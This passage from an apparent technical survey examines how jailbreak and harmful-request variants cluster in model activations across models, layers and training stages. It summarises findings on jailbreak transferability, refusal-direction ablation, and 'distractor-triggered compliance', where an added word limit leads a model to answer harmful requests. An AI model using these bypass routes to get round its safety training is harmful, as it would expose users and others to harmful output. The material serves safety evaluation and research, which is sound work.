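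Gröger and colleagues also found that an item can have similar neighbours in two models even when the distances between items differ. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images and captions, and shuffled the captions to estimate the scores expected by chance. Earlier work had reported that more capable language models were more similar to vision models. After correcting for chance, the correlation between capability and similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbours. In a further check, the distances between nearby items showed no agreement across models.

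If the same is true of harmful-request variants, a benchmark could use the same groups across models, but not the same distances between groups. A developer using distance to estimate how demanding a test is would have to measure it in the model being tested.

The number of prompts also affects how much two models appear to agree. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, compared a vision model with a language model and found that the neighbour score, using ten neighbours, fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. Scores for two models of the same kind stayed stable as the collection grew, so collection size probably affects comparisons between language models less. But a few dozen variants would still test only coarse agreement.

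### Similar models and shared weaknesses

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) used a neighbour measure to study 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They ran 10,000 harmless instructions through each model, took the last token's activation at the layer 80% of the way through the model, and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours. To score two models, they divided the number of neighbour pairs found in both by the number found in either. In the example above, the score would be 2/6, or 0.33.

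The researchers then gave every model 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made by applying 33 techniques to 313 harmful requests, and collected ten responses to each. For each pair of models, they calculated how well the average harmfulness of one model's responses predicted whether the other would give at least one clearly harmful response. They averaged the results for the two directions.

Predictions were never poor for the most similar pairs, but they ranged from poor to good for less similar pairs. Prediction quality was more closely related to similarity among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

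The 380 ordered pairs of the 20 models contain only 190 distinct comparisons, because both measures are the same in either order. The closer relationship among models with at least 14 billion parameters rests on 15 comparisons between six models, three of which are 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Angell and colleagues chose the 80% depth because it predicted shared vulnerability best, which may make the relationship look stronger than it would at a layer chosen in advance. Similar models often come from the same developer, so similar safety training could explain some of their shared weaknesses.

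The study used harmless instructions to keep refusal from affecting the similarity score. This makes the result more interesting, but the score is weak evidence of how harmful variants group. Two models could both represent two cooking questions similarly but differ in whether they represent a translated request and an encoded one similarly. The predictions could also succeed partly because some jailbreak techniques work on most models and others on few.

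The limited evidence on harmful variants is less encouraging. Ball and colleagues found that related attack types clustered less clearly in Qwen and MPT than in the Vicuna models. A better test would calculate neighbour scores from the variants' difference vectors, then check whether models with higher scores also show similar carry-over from safety training.

### Which layers to compare

Angell and colleagues compared layers at the same relative depth, a common choice. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) tested whether layers correspond this way. They used seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which make 42 ordered pairs. For each pair, they trained a small network to predict the second model's activations at every layer from the first model's, and let the network learn which layers to use.

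Deeper layers in one model generally corresponded to deeper layers in the other, but each layer drew on a band of neighbouring layers in the other model. Limiting the network to a single source layer lowered all its scores. For models of comparable size, the full method scored 0.833 on one retrieval measure, while pairing layers by relative depth scored 0.727. On another measure, the two were almost equal (0.455 and 0.447). Relative depth is therefore a reasonable starting point, but a study should also check nearby layers before concluding that two models group variants differently.

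The study used general instructions, and safety signals may be harder to match across models. In HARC, for example, the similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions peaked around layer 12 in Llama but had no such peak in Qwen. Within a single model, how similar two variants look can also depend on the layer. The refusal signal for Bashkir resembled the one for English only in later layers. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that prompts containing strings found by automatic search changed position relative to the refusal direction between layers 18 and 32, while plain harmful and harmless prompts did not.

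The best match from a search over every pair of layers can score high by chance, because two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs to try. Gröger and colleagues address this by shuffling the prompts in one model, using the same shuffle at every layer, and repeating the whole search many times. The real best score should beat most of the best scores from the shuffled data.

Broad divisions seem less sensitive to the choice of layer. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* separated jailbreaks from benign prompts in all eight models it tested, including a Mamba model and models without chat training. In small models, *GUARD-SLM* (2026) found that jailbreaks produced by automatic optimization formed clear clusters at every layer, while plain harmful prompts partly overlapped with benign ones at some layers. These results don't establish that the boundaries between types of jailbreak are also stable.

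### Grouping by a path across layers

Instead of choosing one layer, a researcher could describe each prompt by how a signal changes through the whole model. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* does this for harmfulness. It computes a separate harm direction $v_\ell$ at each layer and measures how closely the last token's activation $h_\ell$ aligns with it:

$$p_\ell = \cos(h_\ell, v_\ell).$$

The values $(p_1,\ldots,p_L)$ form the prompt's path. In Llama 3.1 8B, the values for harmful prompts stayed near zero for about the first eight layers, then rose steadily to about 0.4 or more. The values for harmless prompts stayed flat or fluctuated. The pattern was similar in Mistral, OLMo2 and Qwen3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

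Comparing full paths can separate prompts that look the same at a single layer. Suppose two harmful variants have paths of (0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6) and (0, 0, 0.1, 0.6), and a harmless prompt has (0, 0, 0.1, 0.1). All three paths differ, but the last layer alone groups the two harmful variants together, and the third layer alone groups the second variant with the harmless prompt.

In the experiments, using all the layers helped only slightly. The main method summarizes each path with seven numbers, such as its final value, how consistently it rises, and the layer where it first passes a threshold. On three models, it achieved F1 scores of 86.3 to 89.3 for detecting harmful prompts, which was 0.8 to 1.3 points above the best single layer. A classifier given the raw path scored 85.0 to 88.4, no better than the best single layer, so the gain came from how the path was summarized.

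The best evidence for stability across models is the average layer at which each category first passed the threshold:

| Category | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 7.4 | 5.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Hate speech | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| Cyberattacks | 11.3 | 10.2 |
| Sexual content | 12.7 | 11.9 |
| Direct harmful requests | 14.2 | 13.1 |
| Social stereotypes | 19.4 | 21.3 |

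The order is identical in the two models, which would be very unlikely by chance, but it could come from the text of the prompts. Jailbreaks often disguise their purpose, so it is odd that they look harmful in much earlier layers than direct requests do. The paper describes early layers as processing surface form, so the models may have been responding to the jailbreaks' unusual format.

The study also treats jailbreaks as one category, so it provides no evidence about whether translation, encoding and role-play have distinct paths. Its other stability result is a cosine similarity above 0.97 between harm directions computed from different samples of training data at the same layer of the same model.

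Like the harmfulness and refusal plane, a path discards most of the differences between variants. It is a sensible alternative when the best layer is unknown, but there is little reason yet to think that it gives more consistent groups. Researchers could test this by grouping the same variants both ways in several models and comparing the adjusted Rand indices between models.

### Unstable models and unstable analyses

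Two groupings can disagree because the models differ or because the method gives different results each time it is run. Researchers can test for differences between models by retraining a model from a new random start, and for variation in the method by rerunning the analysis on the same model.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. Probes for linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, had similar scores across runs. The models' answers to multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers whose performance dropped suddenly during training.

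Similar probe scores show that the runs encoded about the same amount of linguistic information, but prompts could still have had different neighbours in each run. The models also had no safety training. The harmfulness scores that Chang and colleagues compared across pretraining runs are more relevant, but their correlation was only 0.74, so a variant could easily change groups from one run to another.

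Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the autoencoders' starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. About 52% reappeared in nearly all of them, and about 10% in almost none. Much longer training still left about 8% of features unstable.

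None of this variation came from GPT-2. The unstable features had relatively little effect on the model's predictions and more often responded to surface details, such as fragments of words. Together, though, they covered much the same region of activation space in every autoencoder, so each autoencoder had apparently divided that region differently.

If attacks are grouped by which autoencoder features must change to restore refusal, the groups may depend on the autoencoder used. Two attacks might change different features in one autoencoder and the same feature in another, even though the model processes each attack the same way in both analyses. Researchers could repeat the analysis with several autoencoders and use only the features that reappear, or compare the subspaces that the features span.

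Repeated analyses of one model also provide a baseline for comparing models. Suppose a researcher clusters one model's activations several times, each time with a new sample of requests. If the resulting groupings have an average adjusted Rand index of 0.6 with each other, an index of 0.55 between two models is weak evidence that the models differ. If that average is 0.95, an index of 0.55 suggests a real difference.

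### Model size and closed weights

Most studies of jailbreak activations use open models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the seed studies use much smaller ones. Larger models might form clearer groups because they interpret more of the disguised requests correctly, or different groups because their safety training is more extensive. Angell and colleagues found a closer relationship among larger models, which is suggestive, but 15 comparisons are too few to support a forecast.

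Researchers with enough hardware could study open models with 70 billion parameters or more, because recording activations requires only running each prompt through the model. The strongest models are harder to study because they are closed. Their developers could compute groupings and publish the assignments without releasing the weights, but outsiders could not check them.

Outsiders can still compare closed models by their responses. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, gave the same prompts to 82 models from 24 providers, including closed ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A separate program turned each response into an embedding. If $\mu_i$ is the table of model $i$'s average embeddings for $m$ prompts, the distance between two models is

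$$D_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\lVert \mu_i-\mu_j\rVert.$$

The researchers used these distances to predict a new model's attack success rate from the rates of similar models. With only five test prompts, combining this method with two simpler estimates gave an average error of 10.8 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for the better simple estimate. Harmless prompts were about as useful for prediction as a typical category of harmful ones, which fits Angell and colleagues' finding that similarity on harmless prompts is related to shared weaknesses.

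This method groups models, so it can't replace a grouping of variants. It could help researchers choose a varied set of open models for activation studies, or find the open models that behave most like a particular closed one. Researchers would first need to test whether two models with similar responses also have similar variant groupings, using open models, where they can measure both. The responses may also reflect a provider's filters, and Helm and colleagues counted requests that a provider blocked as refusals.

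A tester could apply the same idea to variants by embedding a closed model's responses and grouping variants with similar responses. But those groups would largely separate refusals from answers, which is the clearest form of the circularity problem, and would fail the fourth criterion for a shift axis.

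## Whether groupings hold across training stages

Even within a single model, safety training changes the activations that define the groups, so a grouping made before training may not describe the model afterwards. In HARC, for instance, training moved the persona and rewriting clusters toward plain harmful requests but left the code obfuscation cluster near harmless prompts.

No one appears to have clustered the same harmful-request variants at two training stages and compared the groups. The closest studies track activation directions, refusal rates or changes in behaviour across checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). They suggest that refusal directions change most between the base model, which has only had pretraining, and the first fine-tuned version.

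### From the base model to the fine-tuned model

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base, supervised fine-tuned and finished Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. For each version, they computed a refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with the other two.

The researchers then tested whether a direction from one version could steer another. They ablated it while the model processed 100 harmful prompts, and added it while the model processed 100 harmless ones:

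| Model | Source of the direction | Harmful prompts refused (ablation) | Harmless prompts refused (addition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No steering | 21% | 1% |
| Base | Base | 17% | 59% |
| Fine-tuned | No steering | 99% | 1% |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 79% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | No steering | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | Fine-tuned | 36% | 98% |
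| Instruct | Base | 95% | 8% |

The base direction generally failed to steer the later models, except that adding it made the fine-tuned model refuse 85% of harmless prompts. Du and colleagues suggest this may be because that model was already prone to refusing.

The base model refused only 21% of harmful prompts, so its direction may mostly reflect the prompts' content rather than refusal. All three directions came from layer 11, but each came from a different token, and the base model used a simpler chat template. Directions can depend heavily on the token and template, so some of the low similarity may come from these differences rather than from training.

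Results for two other model families were mixed. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the base direction lowered refusal of harmful prompts only from 98% to 87%, while ablating the Instruct model's own direction lowered it to 0%. In Qwen1.5 0.5B, ablating the base direction lowered refusal from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% reached with the chat model's own direction. The Qwen result looks more like a partial success, although Du and colleagues count it as a failure as well.

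The researchers also computed a direction that separates true statements from false ones, and it was very similar in all three Llama models despite fine-tuning. Probes from the base model classified statements in the later models about as accurately as those models' own probes, with differences of less than 4 percentage points.

A grouping based on whole activation vectors could look stable across training because it mostly reflects features that survive fine-tuning, such as topic or language, even if the part of the vectors related to refusal has changed completely. Stable groups would still need a new test of whether they predict failures.

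### After supervised fine-tuning

The fine-tuned and Instruct versions of Llama were trained separately from the same base model, so they are not consecutive stages of one training process. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, followed a single process through five released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. These are the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after direct preference optimization (DPO, a common form of preference training), an intermediate version from reinforcement learning, and the final Instruct model.

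Labunets computed a refusal direction in each checkpoint, then ablated it and measured how much refusal fell on 60 harmful requests. The base model rarely refused, and ablation made almost no difference. The other four checkpoints refused nearly all the requests. From supervised fine-tuning onward, the directions aligned closely with the final model's direction at every layer.

However, ablation reduced refusal much less in the fine-tuned checkpoint than in the three later ones. Similarly, ablating the fine-tuned Llama model's direction left that model refusing 79% of harmful prompts, but ablating the same direction had a much larger effect on the Instruct model, which then refused only 36%. Refusal may come to depend more on a direction during later training even if the direction barely changes. Labunets cautions that the OLMo checkpoints differ in training objectives, data and histories,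 so the comparison can't show which stage caused the difference.

High cosine similarity between checkpoints therefore doesn't show that a grouping still works. Suppose a tester groups variants by their position along the refusal direction, and the positions stay the same from one checkpoint to the next. If the later model relies more on that direction, variants with a weak refusal signal might succeed more often than before, so the groups' failure rates would change even though their membership had not.

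### Similar behaviour with different results later

Refusal rates at one stage can also be poor predictors of what happens in the next. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of one partly trained OLMo 2 1B checkpoint. They finished pretraining each copy on different text, using 500 million tokens, or about 1% of the amount the model had already been trained on. One copy was trained on general web text and another on safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. All six then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusal, followed by the same preference training.

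After supervised fine-tuning, the web copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety copy 88.2%. They also had similar scores for general ability and following instructions. The researchers measured how much refusal each copy lost in the next stage:

$$E = R_{\text{before}} - R_{\text{after}},$$

where $R$ is the refusal rate. During DPO, the web copy lost 32.2 percentage points and the safety copy 24.0. The gap also appeared when the researchers replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task. Both copies learned the arithmetic about equally well, but the web copy lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety copy 6.1. Neither kind of training was meant to change refusal.

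The order of the pretraining text also mattered. Two more copies were trained on both the safety text and a filtered set of web text, in opposite orders. On one set of harmful requests, the score fell during DPO by 2.6 points for the copy trained on the safety text last and by 12.7 points for the copy trained on it first.

This effect may be small in fully trained models. When the researchers trained a checkpoint that had already seen about 4 trillion tokens on the same amount of added text, the difference between the safety and web copies was about 0.5 points instead of 9.1. The safety copy's advantage also came with more refusals of harmless requests. Still, the experiment shows that two models with nearly the same refusal rate can respond quite differently to the same training.

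It is unclear whether activations would have revealed the difference in advance. In a limited check, Lu and colleagues found that positions along a refusal direction did not cleanly separate the web and safety copies. DPO also changed the two copies' weights by almost the same amount. Comparing whole activation vectors might have revealed more, but there is no evidence of this yet.

The study used plain harmful requests rather than disguised ones. During DPO, the web copy's refusal rate fell by 11.7 points on one benchmark and 51.9 points on another. Refusal rates for disguised variants might also fall by different amounts, so a held-out test that a model passes after supervised fine-tuning needs repeating after preference training.

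### Finding what a training stage changed

Activations can also help find weaknesses that appear during a training stage. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, compared OLMo 2 7B before and after DPO. Each example in the DPO data has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. The researchers wanted to know which examples had caused which changes in behaviour, without deciding in advance what changes to look for.

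For each test prompt $p$, they collected an answer $r_0$ from the model before DPO and an answer $r_1$ from the model after it. They ran both answers through the earlier model and averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer. With $\bar{a}$ as that average, the change in behaviour is

$$v_p = \bar{a}(p, r_1) - \bar{a}(p, r_0).$$

They represented each training example $d$ in the same way, by subtracting the average for the rejected answer from the average for the preferred one:

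$$w_d = \bar{a}(p_d, r_d^{+}) - \bar{a}(p_d, r_d^{-}).$$

A high cosine similarity between $v_p$ and $w_d$ suggests that the training example pushed the model toward its new answer, while a strongly negative one suggests that the example pushed it away from that answer.

The researchers put these similarities in a table with one row per test prompt and one column per training example, then clustered both the rows and the columns. Suppose three prompts have similarities of (0.6, −0.5, 0.0), (0.5, −0.4, 0.1) and (0.0, 0.1, 0.7) with three training examples. The first two prompts would go into one cluster because the same examples seem to have influenced them, even if the prompts look different.

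The clustering used no labels, but people had to read the prompts to interpret the clusters. One cluster showed that DPO had taught the model to put more titles in bold, and another that it had taught the model to write longer replies to greetings. A third contained harmful requests with detailed instructions. The model had refused these requests before DPO but answered them afterwards. In the most similar training examples, the answer that complied with a harmful request was wrongly marked as preferred over the one that refused.

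From some of these requests, Xiao and Aranguri identified a behaviour they call distractor-triggered compliance. The model was more likely to answer a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. On 120 such prompts, the model almost never gave harmful answers before DPO, but did so 7.6% of the time after it. Without the added instruction, harmful answers remained rare. With it, the 32-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers about 25% of the time.

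To test whether the suspect training data caused the behaviour, the researchers changed the data and repeated the DPO training. They ranked all 378,341 examples by their similarity to an average vector for the behaviour, then removed or corrected the top 30,000:

| Change to the training data | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
| Remove 30,000 random examples | 6.7% |
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked examples | 2.9% |
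| Swap the answers in 30,000 random examples | 5.0% |
| Swap the answers in the 30,000 top-ranked examples | 1.7% |

Removing the top-ranked examples cut harmful answers by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those examples cut harmful answers by 78%. Swapping the answers in random examples also reduced harmful answers, so not all of the 78% reduction came from choosing the right examples. When the researchers removed only 3,000 examples, rankings from a language-model judge and from a gradient method both worked better than the activation method.

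The clusters seem fairly stable. The researchers found the same main clusters in eight new random samples of prompts and training examples, though they judged this by eye rather than with a measure such as the adjusted Rand index. They also applied the method to OLMo 3 7B, where one cluster contained harmful role-play requests. When they ran each of these prompts 50 times, the model gave harmful answers 39.3% of the time before DPO and 70.0% after it. The method had picked out these prompts because the model's answers changed, so the rates don't apply to role-play in general.

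The clusters can't serve directly as shift axes. A tester needs answers from both checkpoints to assign a prompt to a cluster, so the method fails the fourth criterion. It also has the circularity problem, since vectors that run from a refusal to a harmful answer will resemble each other.

The method is better suited to suggesting new variants for a test. People who write categories by imagining attacks could easily overlook a word limit, which ordinary users often include. The cluster of harmful requests in OLMo 2 also spanned named categories, since it included both role-play prompts and short requests with a formatting instruction. That could mean the same faulty training examples caused both failures. But the retraining experiments measured only the requests with added instructions, so they don't show whether correcting the data would also have fixed the failures on role-play prompts.

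### Harmfulness that remains readable but changes direction

Training can also remove refusal while leaving information about harm in the model's activations. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. This raised the success rate of attacks in a cybersecurity benchmark from between 8% and 31% to between 97% and 98%. The researchers trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using activations from the end of the prompt. In the late layers, the probes still scored above 0.97, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

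The harmfulness direction could still have changed, because the researchers trained a new probe for each checkpoint and each probe could use whatever direction worked best there. In a separate analysis of five models, they found that the direction had turned by an average of 54.4 degrees (a cosine similarity of about 0.58). In Llama 3.2 3B it turned by 72 degrees (a similarity of about 0.31). A probe trained before fine-tuning might therefore work much less well afterward, even though the activations still contain the information.

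How far the direction turned depended on the training. Tian and colleagues also tested a defence that teaches the model to keep refusing eight fixed harmful prompts while it learns from the harmful data. With this defence, the direction turned only 20.4 degrees on average, so a harmfulness coordinate may stay usable through some kinds of fine-tuning but not others.

The refusal signal can also become less reliable. After fine-tuning on a different set of harmful examples, one of the three models had at least a 90% estimated chance of starting its answer with a refusal for 32 of 110 harmful requests. For 22 of these, it began to refuse and then wrote harmful content. A tester who grouped requests by the signal just before the answer would have placed all 22 with the refusals.

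### Freezing or recomputing the groups

A developer who tests several checkpoints can freeze the groups by clustering the variants in one checkpoint and reusing those groups for the others, which keeps scores comparable. The developer can instead recompute the groups by clustering the variants again in each checkpoint. The groups then reflect each checkpoint's own activations, but the scores are less comparable.

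Comparing groups' average attack success rates across training stages can be misleading if the groups change. Suppose attacks succeed 60% of the time with personas, 40% with style rules, 30% with a rarely used language and 10% with a widely used one. If the groups are "framing" and "language", as in the earlier example, their averages are 50% and 20%. Suppose another training stage leaves all four rates unchanged, but the rarely used language moves to the framing group when the developer recomputes the groups. The averages fall to 43% and 10%, so both groups look safer even though the model is just as easy to attack.

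Frozen groups have the opposite problem. The model might process two variants similarly at first, which puts them in the same group, but process them differently after a later training stage. If the developer still treats them as one group, a good result on one variant could hide a failure on the other.

A third option is to freeze the group centres and use them to classify new activations, but this can put many variants in the wrong group. Suppose group A has its centre at (1, 0) and group B at (0, 1), and training turns every activation by 60 degrees. Group A's variants are now at (0.5, 0.87) and group B's at (−0.87, 0.5). Both are closer in direction to the old centre of B, so the tester would put every variant in B. Clustering the new activations from scratch would recover the original two groups exactly. Freezing the list of members is therefore safer than freezing the centres.

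Researchers comparing vectors from different checkpoints can run all the text through one checkpoint. To test whether this choice matters, Xiao and Aranguri computed one steering vector entirely from the pre-DPO model's activations and another using the post-DPO model's activations for the harmful answers. When added to the pre-DPO model, the first vector produced harmful answers to 29% of requests with distracting instructions, and the second to 19%. The two vectors had cosine similarities of 0.89 to 0.96, so DPO had changed the activations only modestly. Mixing checkpoints from before and after supervised fine-tuning would probably be riskier.

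But even if the coordinates stay the same, their meaning may change. Tian and colleagues selected neurons that helped identify harmful requests in the original models, then tracked the same neurons through harmful fine-tuning. Between 44% and 55% became less active. About half would be expected to if each neuron were equally likely to become more or less active, so the count alone doesn't show that the training specifically suppressed signals of harm.

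For held-out tests, the developer needs to fix the groups before safety training starts. Training may move a held-out variant's activations closer to those of variants the model has learned to refuse. If the developer then recomputed the groups, the held-out variant might join the training group, making the test look as if it had always been easy, when the move could be a result of successful generalization. The new groups are still useful for planning the next round of training.

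Deciding which checkpoint to freeze is harder. The base model has had no refusal training, but its refusal direction often works poorly in later models, and the hardest tests in the hate-speech study by Züfle and colleagues came from activations recorded after fine-tuning. The model after supervised fine-tuning may give more relevant groups, but that fine-tuning usually includes examples of refusal. One possible compromise is to fine-tune a copy of the base model on ordinary instructions without any refusals and compute the groups from that copy. It would follow instructions like a chat model, but its groups wouldn't reflect the refusal training that the developer wants to test.

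Developers can avoid some of the trade-off by publishing a success rate for every variant, so that others can average the results under either set of groups. They can also recompute the groups at each stage and compare them with the frozen groups using the adjusted Rand index. If the two sets differ more than repeated clusterings of a single checkpoint do, developers could introduce a new set and score the old and new checkpoints on both.
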